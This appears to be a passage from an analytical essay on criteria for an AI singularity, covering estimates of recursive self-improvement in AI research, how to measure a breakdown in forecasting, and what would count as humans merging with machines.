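METR gave these figures wide margins of error. According to Globaia, an online summary of the assessment, the estimate covers well-specified tasks, METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, and other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) adds that Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence that METR found most useful. Anthropic went public two weeks later. Because of the redactions, outsiders have to take the 80% largely on trust.

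Anthropic's threshold is a sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. If the overall speed-up is 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, the speed-up due to AI is about 1.7, just below the threshold. If the overall speed-up is 3 and AI's share is the same, the speed-up due to AI is 2.6, well above it. METR's uncertainty therefore spans the threshold. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a much higher threshold for its "Critical" level, which requires a new generation of models to arrive in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

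A lower level in that framework, "High", requires a model to help each researcher about as much as a capable mid-career research engineer would, but it doesn't require any particular increase in speed. The Random Archivist reports in the personal blog *2027* that OpenAI gave a new model this rating on 17 November.

### The returns parameter

Whether self-improvement can sustain itself depends on how much further progress extra research produces. Recent models of an intelligence explosion driven by software measure this with *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software is twice as efficient if it reaches the same level of ability with half the computing power.

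Suppose AI does all the research. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But the next doubling takes more work than the last, because the easiest improvements are gone. If *r* is above 1, the extra researchers more than make up for this, and each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. In the growth equation, this corresponds to *b* = 1 − 1/*r*.

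In a 2025 paper on how fast such an explosion might be, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden used 1.2 as their central estimate of *r* and considered values from 0.4 to 3.6. The table shows how much this range matters if the first doubling takes a year.

| *r* | Second doubling | Fifth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 34 months | 64 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 7.6 months |
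| 3.6 | 7.3 months | 1.6 months |

The range includes both improvement that nearly stops and improvement that becomes explosive within a few years. Cunningham and colleagues get a value of about 1 by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort, assuming that both roughly triple each year. They also cite an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold each year, which would raise the value to 2.1. The most recent evidence therefore doesn't narrow the range much, and the central values are close to the threshold between slowing and accelerating improvement.

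### Does the loop sustain itself yet?

The table assumes that AI already does all the research. For the present, when people still do much of it, Cunningham and colleagues follow the effect of an improvement around the whole loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to the research effort, and more research produces better algorithms. They measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. The loop sustains itself if

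(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1.

They put the return to research at about 1 and, using the Epoch Capabilities Index as their scale, estimate the last factor at 6.5. The middle factor therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so every extra point on the index has to make AI research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 differed by one point.

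To see how close the loop is to sustaining itself, Cunningham and colleagues used the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. The best Claude models improved by about 16 points over the same period, so the gain works out at 9% per point. The product of the three factors is then about 0.6, which is too low for the loop to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high. With Redwood Research's figure of 1.55 instead, the gain is only about 3% per point and the product is 0.2.

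But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to be increasing, and they cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. They don't rule out that the loop could soon sustain itself. The data they most need, such as what companies spend on running AI for research, are not public.

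### A statistical test and its scale

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, propose a test that needs no estimates of the separate links. They combine the error rates on a set of benchmarks into one measure of capability, *I*, and record how fast it is rising, d*I*/d*t*. Then they plot the logarithm of the second quantity against the logarithm of the first over a moving window of dates. The slope of the line is the feedback exponent,

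*p* = d log(d*I*/d*t*) / d log *I*.

If the exponent *p* stays above 1, growth reaches infinity in finite time. The test assumes that *p* is at most 1 and rejects that assumption only if the estimate of *p*, minus a margin for statistical error, is still above 1.

This is a definite claim, but it depends on the scale used to measure capability. The exponent can change with the scale, although Jafari and colleagues state that it doesn't. Suppose that one scale gives capability as *e*^*t*. The table shows what the test would find on four scales at the moment when that scale reads 2. All four scales rank every system in the same order.

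| Scale | Reading | Exponent *p* |
|---|---|---|
| *e*^*t* | 2 | 1 |
| *e*^*t* − 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| *e*^*t* + 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| *t* | 0.69 | 0 |

Moving the zero point is enough to make steady exponential growth look like runaway growth or a slowdown. Jafari and colleagues set their zero at a reference date, as in the second row, which makes early growth look safer than it is. The same problem arises with real data. A steady gain of 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index gives an exponent of 0, but Cunningham and colleagues treat capability as *e* to the power of the index, which gives an exponent of 1.

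Jafari and colleagues list the choice of metric as a limitation and recommend repeating the test with separate sets of benchmarks. Agreement between the sets would make it less likely that a biased choice of tasks produced the result, but both sets could share the same arbitrary zero. The product that Cunningham and colleagues calculate is less sensitive to the choice of scale, because stretching the capability scale raises one factor and lowers another by the same proportion, which leaves the product unchanged.

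The test can also easily miss a real explosion. The number of measurements it needs grows with the inverse square of the exponent's excess over 1, so detecting an exponent of 1.1 takes 25 times as many as detecting 1.5. With few and noisy data, the test will hardly ever reject the hypothesis of no runaway. Jafari and colleagues treat a failure to reject it, together with a proven ceiling on resources such as electricity, as a certificate of safety. The ceiling may justify that conclusion, but the test result adds little support for it.

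### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

In "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts that AI may improve but doubts that it can keep up the growth the hypothesis requires. One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

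The returns diminish, but whether they diminish too fast for an explosion is a separate question. Over those roughly four decades, density doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled only a little more than four times, which gives a returns parameter of about 5. Returns diminishing at this rate would have allowed an explosion if chips had been able to do the research on chips and nothing else had held them back. Thorstad's evidence shows that progress needs ever more research, but it does not rule out machines supplying that research.

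His point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. AI researchers still need chips to run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If thinking and experiments can't replace each other, a million AI researchers with the same chips would spend most of their time waiting to use them. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure how far one can replace the other was inconclusive. They also describe how self-improvement could start and then stall. If AI can improve only one of two necessary parts of training, that part soon accounts for almost none of the cost, so further improvements to it hardly matter.

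METR found no conclusive evidence of major obstacles to Anthropic's progress over the next year. This weakens the case for an imminent halt, but Thorstad's argument would also hold if a bottleneck appeared only after five doublings.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. In chess, exponential growth in computing power brought only a steady rise in Elo ratings. But the Elo scale is logarithmic: a 400-point advantage means tenfold odds against the weaker player, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Walsh noted in 2016 that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear on a logarithmic scale. This weakens any argument, for or against an explosion, that relies on the shape of a curve without justifying its scale.

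One of the strongest objections, in Walsh's view, is that being good at a task differs from being good at improving one's ability to do it. Deep learning had made programs much better at recognising speech but not at devising learning algorithms, which people still had to do. AI agents now write training code and run experiments, so part of this objection no longer holds, but the weak results on inventing a new training technique suggest that another part still does. In 2016 Walsh expected machines to surpass us within 30 or 40 years, but he thought people might have to do much of the work of getting them there.

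### Three thresholds

Fully automating research wouldn't necessarily speed up progress. Cunningham and colleagues call research automatable once AI can at least match the improvements human researchers make at the same cost. If AI only just met that condition, a company could replace its whole research staff with AI and progress at the same pace as before.

Progress can also become much faster without sustaining itself. Suppose that every 1% of improvement from outside the loop, such as from new staff, makes AI useful enough to add another 0.5%, which adds 0.25%, and so on. The total is 2%, so AI has doubled the pace. Yet if the company stopped adding staff and chips, each round would be half as large as the last and progress would die away. METR's estimate of a near-doubling is therefore compatible with the finding that the loop can't yet sustain itself. A product of 0.6 would eventually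 multiply the pace by 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement (2026)* compares such feedback with the rate at which further progress becomes harder, and calls the result a recursive reproduction number. Epidemiologists use a similar number to measure how many new infections each infection causes. An epidemic grows when that number exceeds 1, even if hardly anyone is ill yet. Self-improvement can likewise become self-amplifying before anyone notices an acceleration. With *r* at 1.2 and AI doing all the research, the second doubling would take 10.7 months instead of 12, a difference that measurement noise could easily hide.

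Forecasters who discuss recursive self-improvement may thus mean different events. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help. In a METR survey in August 2025, experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that growth in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would triple in pace by 2029. The median expert's estimate was 20% and the median superforecaster's was 8%. The dates and the people differ, but someone could consistently accept both forecasts. Automation could arrive in 2028 without tripling the pace of growth until there are enough chips for the experiments.

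Even a self-sustaining loop might improve AI mainly at tasks whose results a computer can check. Cunningham and colleagues think this kind of narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Software and mathematics could then advance faster than any human team could follow, while the economy, which depends on many things that are harder to check, would grow much as it does now.

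## A future that can no longer be forecast

A company's own records may show whether machines are improving machines, but finding out whether the future has become unpredictable requires comparing people's forecasts with what happened.

### The opaque wall

Vinge thought in 1993 that science-fiction writers had perhaps been the first to feel the coming change. They had once set their galactic empires millions of years ahead, but when they tried to work out in detail what technology might do, they ran into "an opaque wall across the future" that seemed close. In a Vinge novel that Brand (1999) quotes in *The Singularity*, the characters describe the singularity as a place where extrapolation breaks down and the new models are beyond human intelligence.

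Vinge argued mostly by analogy with animals, but his reasoning has four steps:

1. Minds far more intelligent than ours will exist.
2. What those minds decide will largely determine what happens.
3. Nobody can predict the decisions of a mind far more intelligent than their own.
4. People will therefore be unable to predict what happens.

The third step relies on the event horizon school's argument that you would have to be as smart as a mind to predict it. This proves that some of our predictions must fail, but as LessWrong's *Event Horizon Thesis* notes, it doesn't rule out all of them. Vinge's conclusion requires nearly all of them to fail.

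A chess beginner can predict that a grandmaster will beat another beginner without being able to predict the grandmaster's moves. On the Elo scale, a lead of 800 points means odds of about 100 to 1 in favor of the stronger player, ignoring draws. The forecast becomes safer as the gap in ability grows, whereas the idea of a wall implies that it should become less safe.

The beginner can make this forecast only because both players want to win. In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Bostrom also based prediction on goals. He argued that people can influence what the first superintelligences want, because people will build them or become them, and that these minds will have technology advanced enough to make the world fit their wishes. He thought history might therefore follow one of a fairly small number of "tracks", each leading to whatever state best satisfies the values that win out. He also expected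 economic reasoning to predict some of the behaviour of competing superintelligences.

His argument depends on the builders giving their machines the goals they intend, and he granted that a serious mistake could prevent this. Even if we know a machine's goal, we may be able to predict little about the result. For example, nobody knows the answer to Bostrom's question of what the universe would have to look like to contain as much pleasure as possible.

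Vinge had compared our grasp of superhuman minds to a goldfish's grasp of us. The economist Robin Hanson, who collected the 1998 comments, replied that goldfish fail to understand people because they can't think abstractly. Since people can, he argued, someone could explain new concepts to them, and groups already manage systems too complex for any one member. He expected the future to be gradually harder to predict the further ahead one looks, as it always has been, with no sharp cutoff.

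Hanson's reply is stronger on understanding than on prediction. Meteorologists understand the atmosphere well, but it is chaotic, so weather forecasts become random about 15 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. If small errors in measuring today's weather double every two days, a 1% error grows to 100% in about 13 days, and instruments a hundred times as accurate would add only another 13 days. This kind of limit applies to a superintelligence too.

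The physicist Michael Nielsen, another of the commentators, pointed out that physics and mathematics also rule out some possibilities. Signals almost certainly can't travel faster than light, no device can copy an unknown quantum state, and some computing problems provably take too long to solve. These limits should apply to any mind, but we can infer little from them about jobs, wars or governments, and Nielsen wasn't sure how much anyone could say about those.

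In a mailing-list message, *Re: Black Goo*, Bostrom (1997) had already objected to defining the singularity as the point where prediction becomes meaningless. Under that definition, he noted, the singularity would not occur for him if he found one meaningful prediction to make, even in the middle of an explosion of computing power. He proposed to call the point where prediction fails "the horizon" and to keep "singularity" for the explosion. Since a single successful forecast would refute the literal claim, a more useful one is that people will see much less far ahead than they used to, which can be measured.

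### Scoring forecasts

The standard measure for forecasts that state probabilities is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For *n* yes-or-no questions it is

*B* = ((*p*₁ − *o*₁)² + … + (*p*ₙ − *o*ₙ)²) / *n*,

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Perfect forecasts score 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The score means little without a baseline, because some questions are easier than others. A simple baseline is to give every question the base rate, the share of similar events that happened in the past. If that share is 0.2 and stays the same, the baseline scores 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. Skill is the proportion of the baseline's error that forecasters remove:

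skill = 1 − *B* / *B*₀,

where *B*₀ is the baseline's score. The prediction horizon is the furthest ahead at which skill is still above zero. It has nothing to do with METR's task time horizon.

Suppose that forecasters score 0.10 on questions three months ahead. Their skill is 1 − 0.10/0.16 = 0.375. On questions two years ahead they score 0.17, which gives a skill of about −0.06, so they would have done slightly better by repeating the base rate. Their horizon lies between three months and two years, and is 21 months if the score worsens at a constant rate.

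That figure is less exact than it looks. If the gap between forecasters and baseline varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.2, an average over 100 questions has a standard error of 0.02, twice the average gap of 0.01 that made the two-year skill negative. Reducing the standard error to 0.005, half that average gap, would take about 1,600 independent questions.

The choice of baseline matters even more. ForecastBench is an ongoing test in which AI systems and people forecast the same events, and some of its questions come with the current price from a prediction market. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) checked the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August 2026. Among those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none did reliably better after a correction for the number of tests. By that baseline, nobody on ForecastBench has shown any skill.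 But a market price already combines the foresight of many traders, so forecasters could fail to beat it even in a very predictable world. A test for a breakdown in forecasting needs a baseline that involves no foresight, such as the base rate.

Even the base rate can mislead in a time of upheaval. If events that used to happen 20% of the time start to happen 50% of the time, the old baseline's score worsens from 0.16 to 0.34. If the forecasters' score doubled from 0.10 to 0.20 over the same period, their skill would rise from 0.375 to 0.41, although they had become much less accurate. Testers should therefore publish the raw score next to the skill, and update the base rate each year from earlier results.

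### What would count as a breakdown

To compare one decade with another, testers need to ask the same questions in both. Otherwise, a shorter forecast horizon might only mean that the questions had become harder. Testers could write 1,600 questions in eight fields, including elections, wars, prices, disease and technology, and ask them every January with new dates. One question might be whether a given country's governing party will lose its next national election. The set should exclude questions that can be answered with certainty using physics, because forecasters can get them right however far ahead they look.

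One possible rule is that forecasting has broken down if the horizon falls below a quarter of its average over the previous ten years, in at least six of the eight fields, for three years in a row. In the example, the horizon would have to fall from 21 months to about five. Any such threshold is arbitrary, but a quarter is easy to interpret, because the horizon would shrink to a quarter of its length if everything in the world happened four times as fast and forecasters became no better.

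A fall of that size would therefore show that people can predict less far ahead in calendar time, though they might still foresee as many steps as before. For example, someone who can predict the next three product generations can still do so when a generation lasts six months instead of two years.

### How far ahead people could see before

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of probability estimates from 284 experts over about two decades. On average, the experts were barely more accurate than a rule that gave every outcome the same chance, and less accurate than simple extrapolation. Tetlock later wrote that their accuracy declined towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead.

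Some people can forecast further ahead than others. According to Hindustan Times, a 2015 paper by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, could tell events that would happen from events that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead.

How well people can forecast also depends on the subject. In 2023, Tetlock and three colleagues scored forecasts that people had made in 1988 and 1997 about slow-changing matters over the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at forecasting changes to national borders.

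Such studies are rare. In 2019, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy reviewed forecasts of ten years or more and found it hard to learn much from them, because many were too vague to judge, few stated probabilities, and most had no baseline to compare them with. Nobody therefore knows the normal prediction horizon across many fields, and the ten-year average in the proposed rule does not yet exist.

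AI might supply some of the evidence about long-range forecasting. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes the ideal experiment, in which an AI with no knowledge of modern events forecasts what came next, so that researchers could score long-range forecasts immediately. If a few facts about later events leaked into the AI's training data, its forecasts would look better than they were. The experiment would also measure how far ahead the AI can forecast, which may differ from how far ahead people can.

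### Forecasts about AI

One would expect forecasting to break down first in AI, and forecasters have done badly there. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Language models did much better than either group had expected on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters underestimated AI progress most. Across all subjects the two groups did equally well, so general forecasting skill helped little with AI.

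The institute regularly surveys a newer panel of experts and superforecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both groups raised their expectations of AI's impact between summer 2025 and spring 2026. On AI research, however, the median forecasts remained low and the panelists disagreed widely. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of a test of very hard programming problems by 2030.

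The most striking miss was in mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem such as the Riemann hypothesis. That is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6% a year over fifteen years. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one that year, and Astral Codex Ten soon listed their forecast among those that had underestimated AI.

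If judges accept that AI solved one of the problems in 2026, the 5% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.90, which is close to the worst possible. The 60% forecast gets 0.16, although both reflect much the same view of how fast AI was progressing. A test of the prediction horizon therefore has to compare forecasts made equally far in advance.

Other forecasts held up. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, collected predictions for 2025. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that, taken together, the predictions were about right on test scores, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

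Forecasters who are always too low are making a mistake that they can correct. Suppose that two groups predict yearly gains on a test, and that subtracting each prediction from the result gives these errors in points:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Mean error | Mean squared error | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady group | 10 | 11 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 100.5 | 0.5 |
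| Erratic group | 10 | −11 | 9 | −8 | 0 | 91.5 | 91.5 |

The mean squared error is the square of the mean error, or bias, plus the variance of the errors. Anyone who notices the steady group's bias can remove it by adding 10 points to every forecast. The variance measures what the forecasters can't foresee. The steady group has the larger total error, but the future is far more predictable to it than to the erratic group. Estimating the correction from past years and testing it on new ones avoids hindsight. Here, the first three years give a correction of 10, which makes the fourth forecast exactly right.

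Some experts doubt that forecasts about AI are biased. Astral Codex Ten reports their argument that AI's abilities rise together, so the misses of 2022 to 2026 may amount to one large surprise. Ten independent events with a 5% chance each would all happen about once in ten trillion tries, but if they share a single cause, the chance can be as high as 5%. If the misses were one surprise, forecasters who now add a large correction will overshoot.

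Others suspect the forecasting method, because good forecasters usually start from a base rate and adjust it slightly, which works badly if a field keeps breaking its own records. Extrapolating from how models improve with more computing power might work better. The results for 2025 suggest that forecasters can get test scores about right, though one year is little evidence. None of these explanations implies that AI progress has become unpredictable. It would be unpredictable only if the errors stayed large after these problems were corrected.

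### Wars, pandemics and moving horizons

The horizon can also shrink for reasons unrelated to machines. The pandemic cut air passenger numbers by about 60% in 2020, which hardly anyone had foreseen a year earlier. But a pandemic mainly spoils forecasts made before it began. Later forecasts can take it into account, so accuracy soon recovers. The proposed rule therefore requires three bad years in a row and a shorter horizon in most fields. A long world war might still meet both conditions, so a claim that AI caused the breakdown would need separate evidence.

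People also confuse a wall with an ordinary forecasting horizon, which moves forward as time passes. In 2026, a forecaster who can forecast four years ahead can't forecast past 2030, even if nothing unusual happens that year. The table gives the last year this forecaster can foresee in an ordinary world and in one with a wall in 2032.

| Forecasts made in | Ordinary horizon | Wall in 2032 |
|---|---|---|
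| 2026 | 2030 | 2030 |
| 2028 | 2032 | 2032 |
| 2030 | 2034 | 2032 |
| 2031 | 2035 | 2032 |

The two columns are identical until 2028. After that, a real wall stays at the same date, so it gets a year closer every year. Someone who says every year that nobody can forecast more than four years ahead is describing the ordinary horizon.

### Unpredictable to whom?

In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The cup is a seasonal tournament on a forecasting website. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times. A man in Texas had built the winner in less than 150 hours.

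The victory is weaker evidence than it seems. The cup covers only four months, and its human entrants aren't necessarily the best in the world. It also rewards being closest to the truth for longest, which favours a program that can check the news all day. *AI forecasting in 2026* shows how much participation matters. A bot in the spring cup ranked 33rd against all 1,130 people, and still 33rd against only the 54 of them who had forecast more than three-quarters of the questions. At that time, Metaculus's team of professional forecasters had beaten the bots in every comparison.

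The Forecasting Research Institute found in July that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores date from a single exercise in 2024. The firm sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that most of the questions resolved so far are short-range. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI company, is almost as cautious. It compares AI's tournament wins to exhibition results, though it accepts that AI now forecasts nearly as well as skilled people.

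Even so, a definition has to specify whose forecasts count. If unaided people can no longer forecast the future but AI can, people can still use the AI's forecasts. Hindustan Times reports that one company's AI makes a forecast in ten minutes for a few dollars, while a forecast from human superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000. People who rely on an AI with a good record may not understand its reasons, but they know what to expect. Testers should therefore measure at least two horizons, one for people alone and one for people with the best available AI. Only a fall in both would mean that no one could forecast the future any more.

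Better forecasters may also make some things harder to forecast. If many traders can see that a price will rise next month, they buy now, and the predictable rise disappears. Rivals in a war or an election have a reason to do what the other side's AI doesn't predict. So if prices and battles can't be forecast as far ahead as before, better forecasting could be the cause, which is another reason to spread the questions over many fields.

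The AI researcher Marcus Hutter took the difference between observers furthest in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). He imagines a society of software minds ("insiders") running on ever faster computers while ordinary people ("outsiders") watch. For a while, outsiders can record what happens and study it in slow motion, but they fall further behind. If the insiders live a thousand times as fast, each day produces 2.7 years of events for outsiders to watch. Eventually, outsiders can measure only coarse quantities such as heat, and the process looks to them like a physical phenomenon, perhaps a black hole seen from a safe distance.

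Insiders may notice nothing unusual either. If their surroundings speed up as much as their thoughts, the pace of change seems normal to them, and they can plan as far ahead in their own time as before. Hutter asks whether an intelligence explosion has happened if neither insiders nor outsiders experience one.

To support his claim that outsiders are blind, he cites a result from information theory that perfectly compressed data look exactly like random noise. An advanced society has good reasons to compress its data, so its messages might look like noise to us. But people can often predict the effects of messages they can't read. Encrypted bank traffic also looks like noise, yet employees know what day their salary will arrive. Whether outsiders could still forecast their food supply or the price of electricity depends on what the insiders do to the outside world.

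Hutter thinks whether the future can still be forecast depends on whether the explosion is inward or outward. In an inward explosion, the insiders rebuild a fixed amount of matter into better computers, and much of life outside might remain predictable. In an outward one, they convert more and more matter and compete with people for it, which would make forecasts of almost everything unreliable. In 1999, Stewart Brand imagined a milder division, in which the world makes sense only to people near the leading edge of technology. Several of the 1998 commentators thought something similar, and one, Alexander Chislenko, wrote that most people had already reached the point of unpredictability.

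### Finding out afterwards

Bostrom doubts that anyone would notice crossing into the singularity. *Have we reached the AI singularity?* in The Week reports that in 2026 he compared it to falling into a black hole. Someone who falls in passes the event horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing can return, and is cut off from the rest of the universe forever, yet everything seems the same to them.

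The comparison to an event horizon fits a point of no return better than a failure of forecasting, because nothing marks the horizon for a person crossing it, while failed forecasts leave a record. But a physicist can calculate where a black hole's horizon lies from its mass and spin, and nobody has a formula for the point at which history becomes irreversible.

Bostrom is still right that the knowledge would come late. A wall in 2032 would spoil forecasts about 2033 and later, which nobody can score until 2033 at the earliest, so scores can't reveal a wall before people have passed it. Three-month questions would give the quickest answer, about three months after the wall. The proposed rule would take much longer because it needs three bad years.

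The only possible warning of a wall is forecasters' stated uncertainty. If they expected a wall, their probabilities for dates beyond it would drift back towards the base rates, or they would disagree more and more. Murphy and colleagues already measure something similar. In their panel, the experts' own uncertainty and the disagreement between them each account for about half of the variation in the forecasts. A sharp rise in both for every date after a certain year would be worth taking seriously. However, forecasters can lose confidence for no good reason, and there would be no warning of a wall that nobody expected.

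## People who merge with machines

Hutter's outsiders lose track of the software minds because they can't think fast enough to follow them. Kurzweil and others expect people to avoid this by joining their minds to machines, and they treat this merger as part of the singularity or as the singularity itself. One form of the criterion requires people to have merged with machines, and the other requires only that they could if they wanted to.

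Either form can hold without the other. If a safe device went on sale and everyone refused it, people would have the option to merge but nobody would have done so. An army could also give the device only to its officers, so that some people merged while the rest had no option. Vinge reported a similar worry from a reader of his 1993 essay, who thought that amplifying the intelligence of individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". The first form also needs a minimum number of people who have merged, since one volunteer with an implant would have little effect on history.

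### From amplified intelligence to the cloud

Vinge called this route intelligence amplification. He thought it was a much easier way to reach superhuman minds than AI, because the hardest problems of building a mind are already solved in people. He also thought it was under way, since a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. He expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate far faster than speech, to copy and merge parts of themselves, and to grow or shrink to suit the problem.

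Merger with machines is central to Kurzweil's account of the singularity, but its role varies. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, called the singularity "the culmination of the merger" of our biological thinking with our technology, after which nobody will be able to distinguish human from machine. In questions and answers about the book, he called the merger "just the precursor" to the singularity, which comes when machine intelligence redesigns itself too fast for unenhanced people to follow. In a radio interview, WNYC Studios' *The Future Brain*, he said that "basically what we mean by the singularity" is that the non-biological part of our intelligence predominates. He expected that to happen in the 2030s but dated the singularity to 2045, so his definitions don't all describe the same event.

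Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines through robots the size of blood cells, which would travel into the brain and connect it to computers elsewhere. He told Science Friday's *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024) that the singularity means we'll be able to shift our awareness between our own brain and the cloud. This version of the criterion requires only that people have the option. He expects "much deeper thoughts", because a data centre, unlike a brain, isn't limited by the size of the skull. According to Miles's *Ray Kurzweil*, he also expects people to become funnier, sexier and better at expressing love. None of these gains is given a unit of measurement. Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) takes a more measurable condition from Kurzweil's 2024 book, an interface with a few million to a few tens of millions of channels.

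Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, set a much lower bar for merging in his 2017 essay *The Merge*. He wrote that the merge had already started, because phones control what we do, social media feeds control how we feel and search engines control what we think. It could continue through electrodes in our brains, or we could all become "really close friends with a chatbot". He said little about what a merged mind would do. He worried that people and machines might fight over which species dominates, and he hoped that merging would put them on the same team. He has since entered the electrode business with Merge Labs, which The Debrief's *Altman's Merge Labs Joins the High-Stakes Race* describes as a direct rival to Musk's implant company Neuralink.

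Altman's examples show that machines influence how people feel and think, but newspapers and churches do too. In *We're not in the merge*, Hudson (2017) was fairly sure that no merge had begun. He added that the merge isn't quite the same as the singularity, because the merge assumes that the machines will want to bring us along.

### Otto's notebook

In "The Extended Mind" (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a mind can extend beyond the head. They imagined two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook, looks up the address. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga. In their view, if we would count a process as thinking when it happens inside the head, we should also count it when part of it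 happens outside. On this view, Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook.

"The Extended Mind" doesn't count every object that holds information as part of the mind. Otto, its example, always has his notebook with him, can consult it easily, trusts what he finds there without checking, and accepted each entry when he wrote it down. For many people, a phone meets the first three conditions but not the fourth, because most of what they look up on it is new to them. Kurzweil reached a similar conclusion in Fortune's *Can we reverse engineer the brain* (2013), where he called devices outside the body "very literally brain extenders".

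Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected that a thing can be closely connected to a process without being part of it. A pencil helps someone do long division, but it doesn't follow that the pencil does arithmetic. Clark and Chalmers could reply that their conditions exclude most pencils, though it is hard to see why trust and easy access should make written notes part of a person's memory.

The singularity criterion needs a stricter line between merging with a tool and using one, whether or not Otto's notebook is part of his mind. If it is, people began to merge with their tools when they learned to write, some five thousand years ago, so merger can't mark a future break. If it isn't, constant use and trust aren't enough for merger, and a phone doesn't qualify either.

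### Where to draw the line

Having an implanted device would be the easiest criterion to check, but it would count people with cochlear implants as merged with machines. Surgeons have fitted more than a million of these implants, which let deaf people hear but do none of their thinking. The criterion may also exclude what Kurzweil has in mind, because he said in TWiT's *Beyond AGI* that merging is "not going to require surgery".

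Vinge suggested that there might be rules for distinguishing self from others based on the bandwidth of their connection, meaning how much information it carries each second. Surgery for severe epilepsy provides some support for this idea. After surgeons cut the bundle of about 200 million fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, some experiments found that each half acted on information the other lacked. High bandwidth alone can't be enough, however. Vinge estimated that a link into the optic nerve could carry about a million bits a second, but people watching a film take in pictures through that nerve without merging with the projector.

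Testers can also measure dependence by taking the device away and seeing how much worse its owner does. But this measures how much people need a thing, which may have nothing to do with thinking. Otto would do badly without his notebook, but a diabetic would also do badly without insulin.

The remaining candidate is that the machine does some of the reasoning. Tesla Mag's October 2026 article *Neuralink* describes a man with a Neuralink implant who has lost his speech. He thinks "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, and an agent based on xAI's model Grok carries it out on his computer. The agent does the reasoning, but this is much like speaking the same request into a phone. Delegating a task this way doesn't merge him with the machine, because he takes no part in the steps between the request and the result.

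A workable definition has to combine speed with reasoning. We could define a person as merged with a machine if the two work on one problem, exchange intermediate steps in both directions faster than the person could speak or read, and do better than they would with a screen and keyboard. Neuralink's implant is far from meeting this definition because it only reads signals from the brain, so the user still receives the computer's output through the eyes and ears.

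Kurzweil offered a simpler test in 2010. He said in Press and Appearances' *An interview with Ray Kurzweil* that by 2035 nobody would be able to walk into a room and separate the humans from the machines. Anyone could try this in 2035, but a sufficiently lifelike robot would be hard to tell from a human even if no person had merged with a machine.

### Making the option measurable

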